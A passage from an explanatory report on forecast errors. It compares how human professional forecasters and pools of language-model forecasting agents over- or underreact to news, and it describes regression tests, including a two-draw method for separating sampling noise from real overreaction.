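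The average forecast hardly lags on long-term interest rates. The consensus coefficients for five-year and ten-year Treasury bonds and for corporate bonds lie between −0.18 and +0.21, and none is significant. The individual coefficients are all negative. Everyone can see bond prices, so forecasters share much of their evidence, and averaging their forecasts preserves the overreaction they share. Public prices cannot be the whole explanation, because everyone can also see the price of three-month Treasury bills, and the average forecast lags by a wide margin there.

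Interest rate forecasts also had an error that the slopes don't measure. Rates fell for most of the sample, and the average forecast of each rate was too high by about 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points. Forecasters only partly adjusted to the long decline.

The average forecast of federal government spending overreacts, with a coefficient of −0.43. Bordalo and colleagues point out that this series has little persistence and little private noise, so averaging has less noise to cancel.

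### Could something else produce the negative slopes?

Suppose a forecaster types 5.2 instead of 5.0. The mistake raises the revision and lowers the error by the same amount, so typing mistakes alone can create a negative slope. Bordalo and colleagues therefore compared the error in the forecast for one quarter with the revision of the forecast for a different quarter, so that a mistake in one number would affect only one side. The slope stayed clearly negative. This test accounts for separate mistakes in individual answers, but not for a passing mood that shifts all of a person's forecasts at once.

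Forecasters also may not report what they believe. Many may want to stay near the consensus, because being wrong is less embarrassing when others are wrong too. But this would make individuals look too cautious. In the earlier one-update model with rational members, if each member reports the midpoint between their own forecast and the pool's average, the individual coefficient rises from zero to about +0.8. When Bordalo and colleagues allowed for the distance between each person's last forecast and the consensus, the individual coefficients stayed negative and often became more so.

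People who want to stand out have the opposite incentive, and it does lead to overreaction. If it were the main cause, people should overreact more when their names appear next to their forecasts. But overreaction is no stronger in Blue Chip, which names its forecasters, than in the anonymous survey. For the ten-year Treasury rate, the individual coefficient is −0.18 in Blue Chip and −0.19 in the anonymous survey. For top-rated corporate bonds, it is −0.14 in Blue Chip and −0.22 in the anonymous survey. Broer and Kohlhas also compared inflation forecasters from financial companies with those from elsewhere in the Philadelphia survey, and both groups had an individual coefficient of −0.38.

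A forecaster might also worry more about missing in one direction than the other, as a budget office might prefer to underestimate revenue. Such a forecaster would be wrong in the same direction on average, but the average errors in these surveys are close to zero, except for interest rates.

The last objection is that the standard formulas assume normally distributed shocks, which are almost never very large, whereas real economies have financial crises. Bordalo and colleagues simulated rational forecasters who face frequent large shocks, using a particle filter, which tracks a hidden quantity by following many possible values at once. The simulated forecasters' revisions did not predict their errors, so large shocks alone do not make rational people look as if they overreact.

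### Ordinary news and extreme news

Large shocks matter more if forecasters handle them with too simple a rule. Larsen-Hallock, Rej and Thesmar (2022), in *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes*, studied 63,601 consensus analyst forecasts of company sales growth. They grouped the forecast revisions by size and plotted each group's average error, rather than fitting a straight line. On average, small and moderate revisions were too small, while the largest, up or down, were too large. The same S-shaped curve appeared inside and outside the United States and in most industries.

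In their explanation, sales growth has a lasting part and a temporary part, and only the temporary part is ever enormous. If a company grows by 6%, some of that growth will probably continue, but growth of 80% is more likely to come from a one-off event, so the best forecast is a return to near-normal growth. Analysts who always project the same share of current growth forward have to compromise between the two cases, so they carry forward too little of the ordinary growth and too much of the extreme growth.

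Under this account, the average would still lag on ordinary days if every analyst saw the same figures and used the same simple rule, so a positive consensus coefficient does not prove that some analysts have evidence that others lack. Because of the curve, a single slope may describe most revisions well but have the wrong sign for the few that matter most. These data contain only averages, so they don't show whether individual analysts overreact to ordinary news.

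### The dispute over the cause

Economists broadly accept that average forecasts lag the news and that individual forecasters often overreact. They disagree about why, and the explanation matters to anyone who uses an average, because diagnostic expectations and overconfidence predict different reactions to public data.

Broer and Kohlhas, who favour overconfidence as the explanation, rely mainly on inflation forecasts from the Philadelphia survey between 1970 and 2020. They find a consensus coefficient of +1.12 and an individual one of −0.20. For the same variable and survey, Bordalo and colleagues reported a pooled individual coefficient of +0.18, not significantly different from zero. Broer and Kohlhas allowed each forecaster a different average error, looked one quarter further ahead and had a few more years of data. The first difference probably matters, since pooling optimists with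 pessimists pushes the slope up.

Other surveys gave mixed results. In the Livingston survey, which includes academics and non-financial companies, individuals overreacted on inflation, with a coefficient of −0.27. In the European Central Bank's survey, which starts only in 2000, the inflation coefficient was −0.17, too uncertain to show overreaction, and the GDP growth coefficient was +0.41, a sign of underreaction.

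Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, re-examined the Philadelphia series that Bordalo and colleagues had used. On the questionnaire, the bank prints the latest official figure for each variable next to the boxes for the forecasts, so participants can hardly avoid seeing it. They measured the public news for each participant as the difference between that figure and what the participant had expected it to be in the survey three months earlier.

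Researchers split every forecast revision into a part that followed from public news on 14 variables, a part that followed from the earlier forecast, and a remainder, which they took to be mostly private evidence. Forecasters overreacted to the remainder for almost all variables and horizons. They mostly underreacted to public news, and they always stayed too close to their earlier forecasts.

An overconfident forecaster has trusted private signals too much for years, and so overestimates the accuracy of the earlier forecast, which rests on those signals. The forecaster then gives a new official figure too little weight. This underreaction did not appear in the one-update model, where an overconfident forecaster's errors were unrelated to a public release, because that model leaves out the forecaster's past.

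Adam and colleagues then split the remainder into the part that all forecasters shared at that moment and the part specific to each person. People should have reacted more strongly to the shared part and less strongly to their own. When the researchers recalculated the forecasts using only the shared part, the errors shrank for virtually every variable. Forecasters could not have done this at the time, since nobody sees what the others know, but the comparison shows how much accuracy an individual forecast loses to noise.

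In the fitted model, forecasters underestimate the typical size (the standard deviation) of the noise in their private evidence by a factor of 2 to 5. In the one-update model, a factor of 2 would raise the gain from 0.40 to 0.73, and a factor of 5 would raise it to 0.94, compared with 0.60 when θ is 0.5. These results favour overconfidence over diagnostic expectations for most variables. But the remainder is an imperfect measure of private evidence, because it also contains random scatter in people's answers and any public news outside the 14 variables. Overconfidence also cannot explain the averages that overreact, such as the one for federal spending.

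Kohlhas and Walther (2018), in *Asymmetric Attention*, argue that much of this behaviour could be rational. In average forecasts of American output growth, they found that the error (actual growth minus the forecast) has a slope of +0.77 on the latest revision, which shows the familiar lag. But the error also has a slope of −0.15 on the latest growth figure, so the average is too optimistic after strong growth and too pessimistic after weak growth. The average seems to underreact to news overall and overreact to recent growth at the same time.

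Their explanation is that forecasters can't watch everything and choose the most useful indicators. Suppose people buy new cars when the economy is strong and repair old ones when it is weak. A forecaster who watches only new-car sales reacts sensibly to them but misses the repairs. If total spending on cars is high because repairs are high, the economy is weaker than new-car sales suggest, and the forecast is too optimistic. To an economist who sees only the total, this looks like overreaction to good figures, although the error comes from missing the repairs. The theory explains both slopes for the average forecast, but not the negative individual coefficients, because a rational forecaster's own revisions should not predict that forecaster's own errors, however narrow their attention.

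Angeletos and colleagues, whose case for over-extrapolation the last section described, also found little support for theories in which people discount the distant future too heavily or assume that others have not thought things through. Cai gives an example of over-extrapolation, tracing the average Blue Chip forecast of output after oil supply news that raised oil prices by 10%. Forecasters seemed to expect output a year ahead to be about the same as when they made the forecast. Their forecasts were too high while output was still falling and too low once it began to recover.

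### Do the errors last?

The slopes may also change over time. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* concludes that they do for inflation forecasts from 1970 to 2021, and the results of Broer and Kohlhas suggest the same. In their data since 1992, the consensus coefficient for inflation is +0.57, about half its value over the whole period, and the individual coefficient is −0.38, nearly twice its whole-period value.

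Pfäuti (2022), in *Inflation*, estimated the gain, which is the share of an inflation surprise that professional forecasters pass into their next forecast. It was 0.70 before 1990 and 0.41 afterwards. He argues that people follow inflation less closely when it is low and steady, because doing so benefits them less. If so, the gain depends on circumstances and is not a fixed trait of the forecaster. His estimates are hard to reconcile with those of Broer and Kohlhas, however, because a lower gain makes the average lag more in the one-update model, but they found that the average has lagged less since 1992.

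An unstable slope is a poor tool for correcting forecasts. A regression over 50 years uses data from the whole period, which nobody had at the time. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation* (Eva and Winkler, 2023) tested whether such regressions could predict forecast errors outside the data used to fit them. Often they could not, and they would not have helped forecasters in real time. Notable exceptions included the steady upward bias in interest-rate forecasts, which does not depend on forecasters' revisions.

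## How to test a pool of AI forecasters

The operator of a pool of AI forecasters can choose the questions and dates, save everything each agent reads, and run an agent again on the same material. Human survey participants answer each question once, and nobody records what they had read beforehand. The operator can therefore run a cleaner test than economists can, but has to plan it in advance, because it's impossible to reconstruct most of the necessary records later.

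### Collecting the forecasts

The test needs a list of fixed targets, such as the first published figure for US consumer price inflation in March, and one source to settle each. The operator should complete the list before anyone knows the outcomes. Adding targets later because they produced surprising news will make the pool look slow, since a surprise means that forecasts had not moved far enough.

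Every agent then forecasts every target on at least two dates before the target resolves. The same agents must answer on every date. Suppose three agents give an event a 40%, 50% and 90% chance, and the agent at 90% crashes before the next round. The average falls from 60% to 45% although no agent has changed its forecast. A new model version can have a similar effect, so the operator should also keep the versions fixed.

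The dates must be far enough apart for news to arrive between them. Without news, a correct agent's revision is only the difference between the random variations in its two answers. Variation in the later answer raises the revision and lowers the error by the same amount, while variation in the earlier answer affects only the revision. The slope is therefore −0.5, however small the variations are. This makes hourly forecasts a poor choice for this regression unless the operator picks pairs with news between them.

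For every forecast, the operator saves the prompt, the time and the full text of each document the agent retrieved. With these records, the operator can rerun an agent on identical evidence, see which evidence was private, and look for documents that gave away the answer. The records should also show which old documents were still in the prompt. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) found that models often made spurious updates when they received all the accumulated news instead of only the latest item, even when human forecasters had not changed their forecasts.

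### Running the two regressions

In the individual regression, each row contains one agent's error and revision on one question. Each agent should have its own constant term because some may be habitually optimistic or pessimistic, like some forecasters in the human surveys. For the consensus regression, the operator averages the pool's forecasts on each date and calculates one error and one revision per question from those averages.

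Probabilities work the same way, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. Suppose three agents forecast whether a central bank will cut interest rates. They move from 40%, 50% and 45% to 60%, 55% and 65%, and the bank cuts. Their revisions are +0.20, +0.05 and +0.20, and their errors are +0.40, +0.45 and +0.35. The consensus moves from 45% to 60%, a revision of +0.15 with an error of +0.40.

All four errors are positive only because the event happened. Over many questions, the errors of a correct agent cancel out. Suppose an agent raises its probability from 50% to 60% on 100 questions. If 60 of the events happen, the errors average zero. If only 55 happen, the errors average −0.05. Dividing that by the revision of +0.10 gives a slope of −0.5, which means the agent moved twice as far as it should have. The operator should run the regression on probabilities, not log-odds, because an outcome of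 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds.

A test that uses yes-or-no questions needs a large sample. The standard error of the slope is roughly the typical error divided by the product of the typical revision and the square root of the number of questions. If the typical error is 0.4 and the typical revision is 0.1, 400 independent questions give a standard error of 0.2, which is too large to distinguish a slope of −0.33 from zero with much confidence. With 1,600 questions, it falls to 0.1. Numerical targets such as inflation need fewer questions if news accounts for more of the final error.

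Adding agents helps less than adding questions. Twenty agents and 100 questions make 2,000 rows but only 100 outcomes, and an outcome that surprises every agent makes all 20 errors large. In the one-update model with 20 overreacting members, a calculation that treats the rows as independent gives a standard error about a third of its true size. Clustered standard errors correct for this by allowing errors within a group to be related in any way. The operator should cluster by question, and also by date, because one event such as a stock market crash can affect many questions.

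*The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) compares forecasts of American inflation figures from the prediction market Kalshi with those from a Reuters poll of economists. It clusters standard errors on the 79 releases because forecasts of the same release at different horizons are not independent. It also helps to plot the average error against the size of the revision, as Larsen-Hallock and colleagues did, because a straight-line fit can hide opposite errors after small and large revisions.

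Finally, the operator recomputes the consensus coefficient for smaller pools of, say, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 agents. For each size, a program picks that many agents at random, averages their forecasts and runs the consensus regression, then repeats this a few hundred times. The average coefficient at each size shows how it changes as the pool grows. In the one-update model, private evidence makes the coefficient rise with pool size, and the shape of the curve depends on what causes the individual agents' coefficients.

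### When the agent already knows the answer

A language model asked to forecast last year's inflation may have the actual figure in its training data. A search tool can also return a page written or updated after the event. In either case, the forecast partly reflects the known outcome, so its errors no longer show how the agent responds to news.

Suppose a leaked document moves each agent's later forecast one fifth of the way to the true outcome but doesn't affect the earlier one. In the one-update model, a member with θ = 0.5 then has a slope of −0.16 instead of −0.33, and the consensus coefficient of a large pool falls from +0.67 to +0.47, so the member's overreaction and the pool's underreaction both look milder than they are. A member with the correct gain has a slope of +0.23 and appears to underreact. Memories from training are harder to trace because they can affect both forecasts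 and are likely to be stronger for famous outcomes.

Researchers have tried several safeguards against models using knowledge of events after the forecast date. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, told a model to play the chief financial officers of specific companies on specific past dates and to ignore anything later. With a cutoff of 14 February 2020, its optimism about the economy did not fall ahead of the pandemic, so the instruction seems to have worked in that quarter. Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, asked their model to recall past economic figures directly, and its errors were on average 16 times as large as when it estimated current figures from supplied data. Eliseev and Seleznev, in *Fake Date Tests*, check for knowledge of the future by testing how sensitive a model's forecasts are to the prompt.

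The safest way to test a pool is to ask about events that have not happened yet. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, 2026) had four AI agents estimate 16 American economic indicators hourly before each official release. As a check, they kept the agents running for five days after the release, and the estimates jumped to the published value. The same jump could go unnoticed in a backtest if the search tool does not block pages published after the forecast date.

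### Sampling noise looks like overreaction

The main trap in the individual regression is sampling noise, as when a model answers 62% and then 57% on the same evidence.

In the one-update model, a member with the correct gain of 0.4 makes revisions with a variance of 0.4, and its slope is zero. Adding sampling noise with a variance of 0.2 to its answer raises the variance of its revisions to 0.6. Like the typing mistakes in the human surveys, noise that raises the revision lowers the error, so the covariance of the two becomes −0.2. The slope is then −0.2/0.6 = −0.33, the same as for a noiseless member that overreacts with θ = 0.5. An operator who mistook this noise for overreaction and told the agent to react less would make a correct reaction too small.

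If a member both overreacts and is noisy, the regression exaggerates the overreaction. With θ = 0.5 and the same noise, the slope is −0.5/1.1 = −0.45. If a member underreacts, noise can turn the slope from positive to negative. With a gain of 0.3, the slope is +0.33 without noise but −0.29 with a noise variance of 0.2.

Noise between repeated calls can be a small share of the variation in forecasts but a large share of the variation in revisions. Graham and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for each of 6,075 forecasts three times on the same input, and found that about 96% of the variation lay between survey responses and about 4% between repeated calls. A revision is the difference between two forecasts of the same thing, so the large differences between questions cancel out but the noise remains. Suppose forecasts have a variance of 100 across questions, including 4 from noise, and real news gives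 revisions a variance of 8. The noise in the earlier and later answers adds 4 each, so the recorded revisions have a variance of 16. A correct agent would then have a slope of −4/16 = −0.25.

### Drawing each forecast twice

Because an operator can run an agent again, there is a simple way to remove the noise. On each date, the agent produces two separate forecasts, A and B, from the same prompt and the same saved evidence. The operator then uses revision B as an instrument for revision A. An instrument is a variable that contains the signal of interest but not the contamination. In this case it means calculating

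slope = covariance(error A, revision B) / covariance(revision A, revision B).

Both draws respond to the same evidence, but the noise in A is unrelated to the noise in B. In the example with the correct gain and a noise variance of 0.2, the covariance between error A and revision B is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so the slope is zero. For a member with θ = 0.5, that covariance is −0.3 and the covariance between the two revisions is 0.9. Both are the same as without noise, so the slope stays at −0.33.

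| Member | Ordinary regression | Two-draw regression |
|---|---|---|
| Correct gain, no noise | 0 | 0 |
| Correct gain, noise variance 0.2 | −0.33 | 0 |
| θ = 0.5, no noise | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| θ = 0.5, noise variance 0.2 | −0.45 | −0.33 |

The two draws must share the evidence and nothing else. If draw B runs its own search and finds different documents, it behaves like another member of the pool. In the one-update model with θ = 0.5, draws with independent evidence would give a slope of +0.67, and an overreacting agent would seem to underreact. The earlier forecast also needs two draws. If the test compares A and B with the same noisy earlier answer, that noise enters both revisions and moves the slope for θ = 0.5 closer to zero, from −0.33 to −0.27. When an agent normally sees its own earlier forecast, each draw should see only the earlier forecast from that draw.

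Averaging several draws removes part of the bias. Graham and colleagues used the mean of their three calls as the forecast. In the example above, averaging three draws would shrink the slope for pure noise toward zero, from −0.33 to −0.14, and averaging ten would shrink it to −0.05. The two-draw method removes all of the bias, but with a noise variance of 0.2 its standard error is about one and a half times that of the ordinary regression. The operator can make up for the lost precision by using more questions.

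The method removes only what varies between runs. If an agent misreads an article the same way in both draws, the mistake counts as a reaction. Some operators turn off the randomness in a model's output, which makes the draws identical, but the answer can still depend on trivial features of the prompt. Changing the prompt's wording or the order of the documents between draws reveals that variation.

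### What the smaller pools reveal

Comparing pools of different sizes gives a further check. The next table shows four pools whose members all have an ordinary individual coefficient of −0.33 in the one-update model. Members either have separate private signals or share one signal, and they either overreact (θ = 0.5) with no sampling noise or use the correct gain with a noise variance of 0.2.

| Pool | 1 agent | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
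|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private evidence, overreaction | −0.33 | −0.05 | +0.28 | +0.45 | +0.55 |
| Private evidence, sampling noise | −0.33 | +0.05 | +0.61 | +0.96 | +1.20 |
| Shared evidence, overreaction | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Shared evidence, sampling noise | −0.33 | −0.20 | −0.09 | −0.05 | −0.02 |

When all members have the same evidence, averaging can remove sampling noise but not overreaction, so the curve either rises to zero and stops or stays flat. It rises above zero only when members have private evidence. Both pools with private evidence lag, but the noisy one lags much more because its members pass on only 0.4 of their signals instead of 0.6. The difference in height between these two curves is hard to interpret in practice because nobody knows the correct gain beforehand, so the two-draw regression is still necessary.

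One other common explanation for a rising curve is that some agents have not updated since the news came out. Suppose all agents see the same evidence and use it correctly when they update, but a fifth have not yet done so. The agents that did update have slopes of zero, and the rest have no revisions, so the individual coefficient is zero. The average has moved only 80% as far as it should have, so the consensus coefficient of a large pool is 1/0.8 − 1 = +0.25. The operator can check for this by counting unchanged forecasts.

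### Noise in human forecasts

Economists have the same problem with human forecasters but can't rerun them. Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying noise in survey expectations*, used a statistical model instead. Theories of how people form expectations imply that individual forecasts are made up of a few common components, to which each person responds with a different strength. The model treats whatever these components can't explain as noise. By this measure, noise accounts for 10% to 30% of the mean squared error of professional forecasts, about as much as systematic bias does. Some private evidence could also be counted as noise, since the two are hard to tell apart from the forecasts alone.

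Noise also grows with the forecast horizon. In *Noise in Expectations*, de Silva and Thesmar (2024) found that analysts beat statistical models in the short run but did worse than them in the long run. The analysts' noise and bias both rose strongly with the horizon, while their information advantage faded quickly. De Silva and Thesmar show that rising noise is enough to reverse the sign of the error-on-revision slope at longer horizons, whether or not anyone over- or underreacts. For example, suppose the member with a gain of 0.3 has a noise variance of 0.05 for a forecast one month ahead and 0.2 for a forecast one year ahead. Its slope is +0.09 at one month and −0.29 at one year, even though it reacts to news in the same way. An operator should therefore run the test separately for each horizon.

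Sung (2021), in *Macroeconomic Expectations and Cognitive Noise*, argues that noise can explain the whole human pattern, including the lag of the average. Sung proposes that people make random errors both when they process new information and when they remember old information, and that both kinds of error are needed to match the data. If this is right, some of what the last section called overreaction is noise. The two-draw regression could settle directly whether the same is true of language models.

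### Tests based on how much beliefs move

The error-on-revision regression has to wait for outcomes. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed a test that needs only the sequence of forecasts. It compares two quantities, the movement of a probability and the reduction in its uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a forecaster who uses its evidence correctly, the two must be equal on average:

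average of Σ(p_t − p_{t−1})² = average of [p_start(1 − p_start) − p_end(1 − p_end)].

Suppose a question starts at 50% and the evidence justifies a move to either 70% or 30%, with equal probability. The movement, measured as the squared change in the forecast, is 0.2² = 0.04, and uncertainty also falls by 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21. When the question resolves, a 70% forecast jumps to 100% seven times in ten and to 0% three times in ten, for an average movement of 0.21. Total movement is therefore 0.25, equal to the starting uncertainty. An overreacting agent goes to 80% or 20% instead. Its movement is 0.09 at first and 0.22 on average at resolution, for a total of 0.31, which is more than the starting uncertainty. An average that lags moves too little. If it reaches 70% in two steps of ten points, its movement is 0.02 before resolution and 0.21 on average at resolution, for a total of 0.23.

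Sampling noise inflates movement as well. If each answer has a noise variance of v, noise adds 2v of spurious movement to every revision, because a revision is the difference between two noisy answers. A standard deviation of five percentage points means v = 0.0025, so thirty daily revisions would add 0.15, more than half of the correct total for a question that starts at 50%.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, measured the effect by adding noise to the reported beliefs of a simulated forecaster that updated perfectly. The movement test should have found no excess, but it found 0.024 per step. The Martingale score, which regresses the change in a belief on the earlier belief, should also be zero for a correct forecaster, but it was −0.035, a sign of overreaction. When they used the belief from one step before the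 earlier belief as the instrument, the score became +0.002. This correction works with a single draw per date, but it needs at least three dates and noise that is unrelated from one date to the next.

Akke and colleagues estimated the noise in the movement test from consecutive changes. A random upward error in one answer raises one change and lowers the next, so noise makes consecutive changes point in opposite directions. After this correction, the excess for the simulated forecaster was −0.001. But an agent that really overreacts also tends to reverse itself, so the correction can remove part of the real overreaction. The operator can avoid this problem by drawing two answers on the same evidence. The average squared difference between them is exactly 2v, which the operator can subtract for every revision. Even after their correction, Akke and colleagues found overreaction in five leading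 models that were choosing laboratory experiments.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) introduced the score and did not correct it for noise. Its tests covered six models and included forecasting questions. Models that reasoned step by step usually moved further in the direction they already leaned. Noise can't explain that result, since it pushes the score the other way. The models received no new outside evidence while reasoning, so the finding doesn't show how the agents would respond to news.

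### Tests on pools of language models so far

No study published by early December 2026 appears to report both coefficients for the same pool of language models. Several studies have come close to testing whether such pools show the pattern found in human surveys, but the question is still open.

The earliest study is Bybee (2023), *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations*. Bybee took 300 random *Wall Street Journal* articles from each month between 1984 and 2021 and asked GPT-3.5 whether each headline would raise or lower quantities such as inflation and employment. The model's expectation was the share of "increase" answers minus the share of "decrease" answers, among those that gave a direction. Bybee then regressed the errors of the Philadelphia survey's average forecast on this expectation and got a statistically significant slope of 0.14. When GPT-3.5 expected increases, growth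 or inflation tended to come in above the professionals' average forecast, so the professionals had not fully taken in news that was already published.

That result is about the human average. GPT-3.5 gave directions, not numbers, so it had no forecast of a fixed target to revise and no forecast errors of its own. Bybee checked for leakage by using articles published after the model's training data ended, and the model's answers still correlated with the surveys.

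Hansen and colleagues simulated the Philadelphia survey. They gave GPT-4o mini the biographies of real participants, the economic data available at the time and the previous survey's median forecasts, and asked for forecasts of the current quarter and the next four. For real GDP and unemployment, the simulated panel was more accurate than the human participants in 63% to 81% of surveys. Consecutive simulated surveys include forecasts of the same quarter, so the answers could be used in both regressions, but Hansen and colleagues compared accuracy instead. Because the simulated forecasters all received the same data, such a panel can show whether language models overreact to shared evidence, but it can't reproduce the effect of private evidence. Most of the simulated surveys also fall within the period that the model's training data covers.

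Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, did something similar for the European Central Bank's survey, with 2,368 invented economists played by GPT-4o. Their median was about as accurate as the human panel's, but their answers were much closer together. The typical standard deviation for the current year's inflation was 0.03 percentage points, against 0.16 among people. When members answer almost identically, the individual and consensus coefficients must be almost equal, so adding members to this panel would not give the two coefficients opposite signs.

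In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the individual regression on a language model, Qwen3-32B, in a controlled forecasting experiment and found negative slopes in all six conditions. A test of a pool would also need the average forecast of several forecasters with different evidence.

Zhao and colleagues probably have the most suitable existing data, and they have published them with their code. Their agents search the web separately, revise forecasts of fixed targets and can't know the outcomes. The revisions also line up with economically important events, so they contain some real reaction to news. But the data cover six months of 16 indicators, nearly all monthly, which gives fewer than 100 releases, and four agents are too few to trace a curve up to 20 agents. Anyone using the data would also have to choose forecasts made before and after real news, because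 most consecutive hours contain little of it.

### Reading the results

Each row of the table assumes a single cause, but real pools will often mix several. The consensus column refers to the largest pool available. Leaked outcomes can distort any row, so it makes sense to check the evidence log before drawing a conclusion. Bordalo and colleagues reported the pattern in the third row for people, except that they could not ask each person the same question twice.

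| Individual coefficient, ordinary | Individual coefficient, two draws | Consensus coefficient | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | Zero | Agents share the same evidence and use it correctly |
| Zero | Zero | Positive | Agents use private evidence correctly; if many forecasts are unchanged, part of the pool has not updated |
| Negative | Negative | Positive | Agents overreact to private evidence, and the average still lags |
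| Negative | Zero | Positive | Agents use private evidence correctly, and sampling noise imitates overreaction |
| Negative | Negative | Negative | Agents overreact to shared evidence, or overreact so strongly to private evidence that the average does too |
| Negative | Zero | About zero | Agents use shared evidence correctly, and averaging removes their sampling noise |
| Positive | Positive | Positive | Agents underreact to their own evidence |

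## How single language models respond to news

Whether language models overreact to news depends on the task. They tend to overreact when they extend a series of numbers or judge one experimental result at a time. Agents that follow a question through weeks of news often underreact, staying too close to their first forecast. If every member of a pool underreacts to what it has read, the average lags even when all members have read the same things.

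### Overreacting, clinging and hedging

Suppose a piece of news should move a forecast from 60% to 80%. An overreacting agent goes to 90%, and an underreacting agent stops at 70%. A hedging agent pulls every forecast toward 50%, whether or not there is news. If its forecasts are two thirds as far from 50% as they should be, it goes from 57% to 70%. All three agents end up ten points from the correct probability, so they have the same expected Brier score, 0.17, compared with 0.16 for the correct forecast.

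A negative individual coefficient identifies the overreacting agent, because clinging and hedging both produce positive ones. News that should move a forecast back toward 50% distinguishes those two. If the correct probability falls from 80% to 60%, the clinging agent stops at 70%, which is too high, while the hedging agent goes from 70% to 57%, which is too low.

| Agent | News worth 60% → 80% | News worth 80% → 60% | Individual coefficient |
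|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% → 80% | 80% → 60% | 0 |
| Overreacting | 60% → 90% | 80% → 50% | −0.33 |
| Clinging | 60% → 70% | 80% → 70% | +1.00 |
| Hedging | 57% → 70% | 70% → 57% | +0.50 |

An agent may keep an old forecast because it read the news but gave it too little weight, which is underreaction. Its forecast may also be stale, meaning that it never saw the news, perhaps because it did not search again. An operator who has saved the agent's evidence can find out which by giving it the missing article and asking again. If the forecast then moves as far as it should, it was stale.

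The ordinary regression can make a stale agent look like an overreacting one. If an agent's answers don't respond to the news and vary only through sampling noise, its slope is −0.5, as it is for a correct agent in a period without news. The two-draw regression avoids this error. The revisions in the two draws are unrelated, so their covariance is about zero and the method gives no usable slope.

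### Series of numbers

The clearest evidence of overreaction comes from Gao and colleagues, who gave the open model Qwen3-32B a forecasting game that Afrouzi and colleagues had designed for about 207 human participants. Each player sees 40 past values of an artificial series and forecasts the next two, then sees the next value and forecasts again. Each value is therefore forecast two steps ahead and again one step ahead. The change between the two forecasts is the revision, and the gap between the second forecast and the actual value is the error. The series follow the same rule as the moving target in the earlier model, with six levels of persistence ρ from 0 to 1. People saw a graph, while the model read the numbers and gave its forecasts as expected changes.

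The individual coefficient was −0.46 for the series with no persistence and rose steadily to −0.26 for the random walk, where ρ is 1. Human players' coefficients followed the same order and were most negative for the least persistent series. Sampling noise can't explain much of this, because Gao and colleagues switched off the randomness in the model's output.

In a random walk, the best forecast is the latest value. A slope of −0.26 means that when the model raised a forecast by 10, the rise was 2.6 too large on average. The slope is harder to interpret when ρ is 0. Past values then don't help predict future ones, so the best forecast is always zero and the model should never revise. Suppose it instead forecasts a times the latest value, both one and two steps ahead. With x_t as the latest value, the model's revision is a(x_t − x_{t−1}) and its error is x_{t+1} − ax_t, so the slope is −a²/(2a²)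 = −0.5 for any nonzero a. A slope near −0.5 therefore shows that the model reacts to meaningless movements, but not how strongly.

The overreaction persists when the prompt is reworded. When the prompt told the model that it was a sophisticated rational investor, the slopes hardly changed. When the prompt described the bias and told the model to avoid it, the slope for the random walk shrank to −0.15, but the slope for the series without persistence only went from −0.46 to −0.44. Further training on correct forecasts removed most of the bias.

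Qwen3-32B also extrapolated from recent returns when Gao and colleagues asked it to forecast monthly returns for companies in the S&P 500. They gave it each stock's last twelve monthly returns, without names or dates. If one stock had beaten another by 10 percentage points in the latest month, with the other months equal, the model forecast a return about 3.9 points higher for the next month, a weight of 0.39. The weight was 0.11 for the month before that and 0.03 for the oldest month. Actual stocks that have just done well tend to do slightly worse next. After training on actual returns from earlier years, the model gave the latest month a weight of −0.12.

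Gao and colleagues built this test on earlier work by Chen, Green, Gulen and Zhou (2024), who had ChatGPT-4 rank stocks by expected return, as people do in an online contest. ChatGPT-4 also favoured recent winners and gave the latest returns the most weight. These studies relate forecasts to past returns rather than forecast errors to forecast revisions, so they don't yield an individual coefficient. Past returns are also evidence that all members of a pool would share, so averaging their forecasts would not remove the bias.

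### One result at a time

The overreaction also appears in newer models and when the evidence is written in words. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on biological hypotheses, typically that a drug raises the activity of a particular gene in a line of cancer cells. Each model read up to 16 results from related experiments and, after each one, stated the probability that the hypothesis was true. An experiment the model never saw determined the correct answer, and half of the hypotheses were true.

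Igoe and colleagues measure each update in log-odds and compare it with the actual change in the odds that the hypothesis is true. A slope of 1 means the updates are the right size, and a slope below 1 means they are too large. Subtracting 1 from this slope gives the log-odds counterpart of the error-on-revision slope. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and a model goes from 50% to 90% after one result. It has moved from odds of 1:1 to 9:1, but the outcomes justify only 3:1, which is 75%.

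The models' slopes were below 1, which means they overreacted. Their answers also depended on the order of the results, although the same results should lead to the same final probability in any order. Some of the measured overreaction may be sampling noise, but the overreaction that Akke and colleagues found in leading models remained after they corrected for such noise.

Igoe and colleagues call the untrained models underconfident, meaning that their stated probabilities were too low and hypotheses came true more often than the models indicated. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about three times in four, yet their Brier scores were no better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Hedging, which the word "underconfident" suggests, can't produce that result alone. When half the hypotheses are true, a forecaster that ranks them sensibly and only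 shrinks its probabilities toward 50% still scores better than 0.25.

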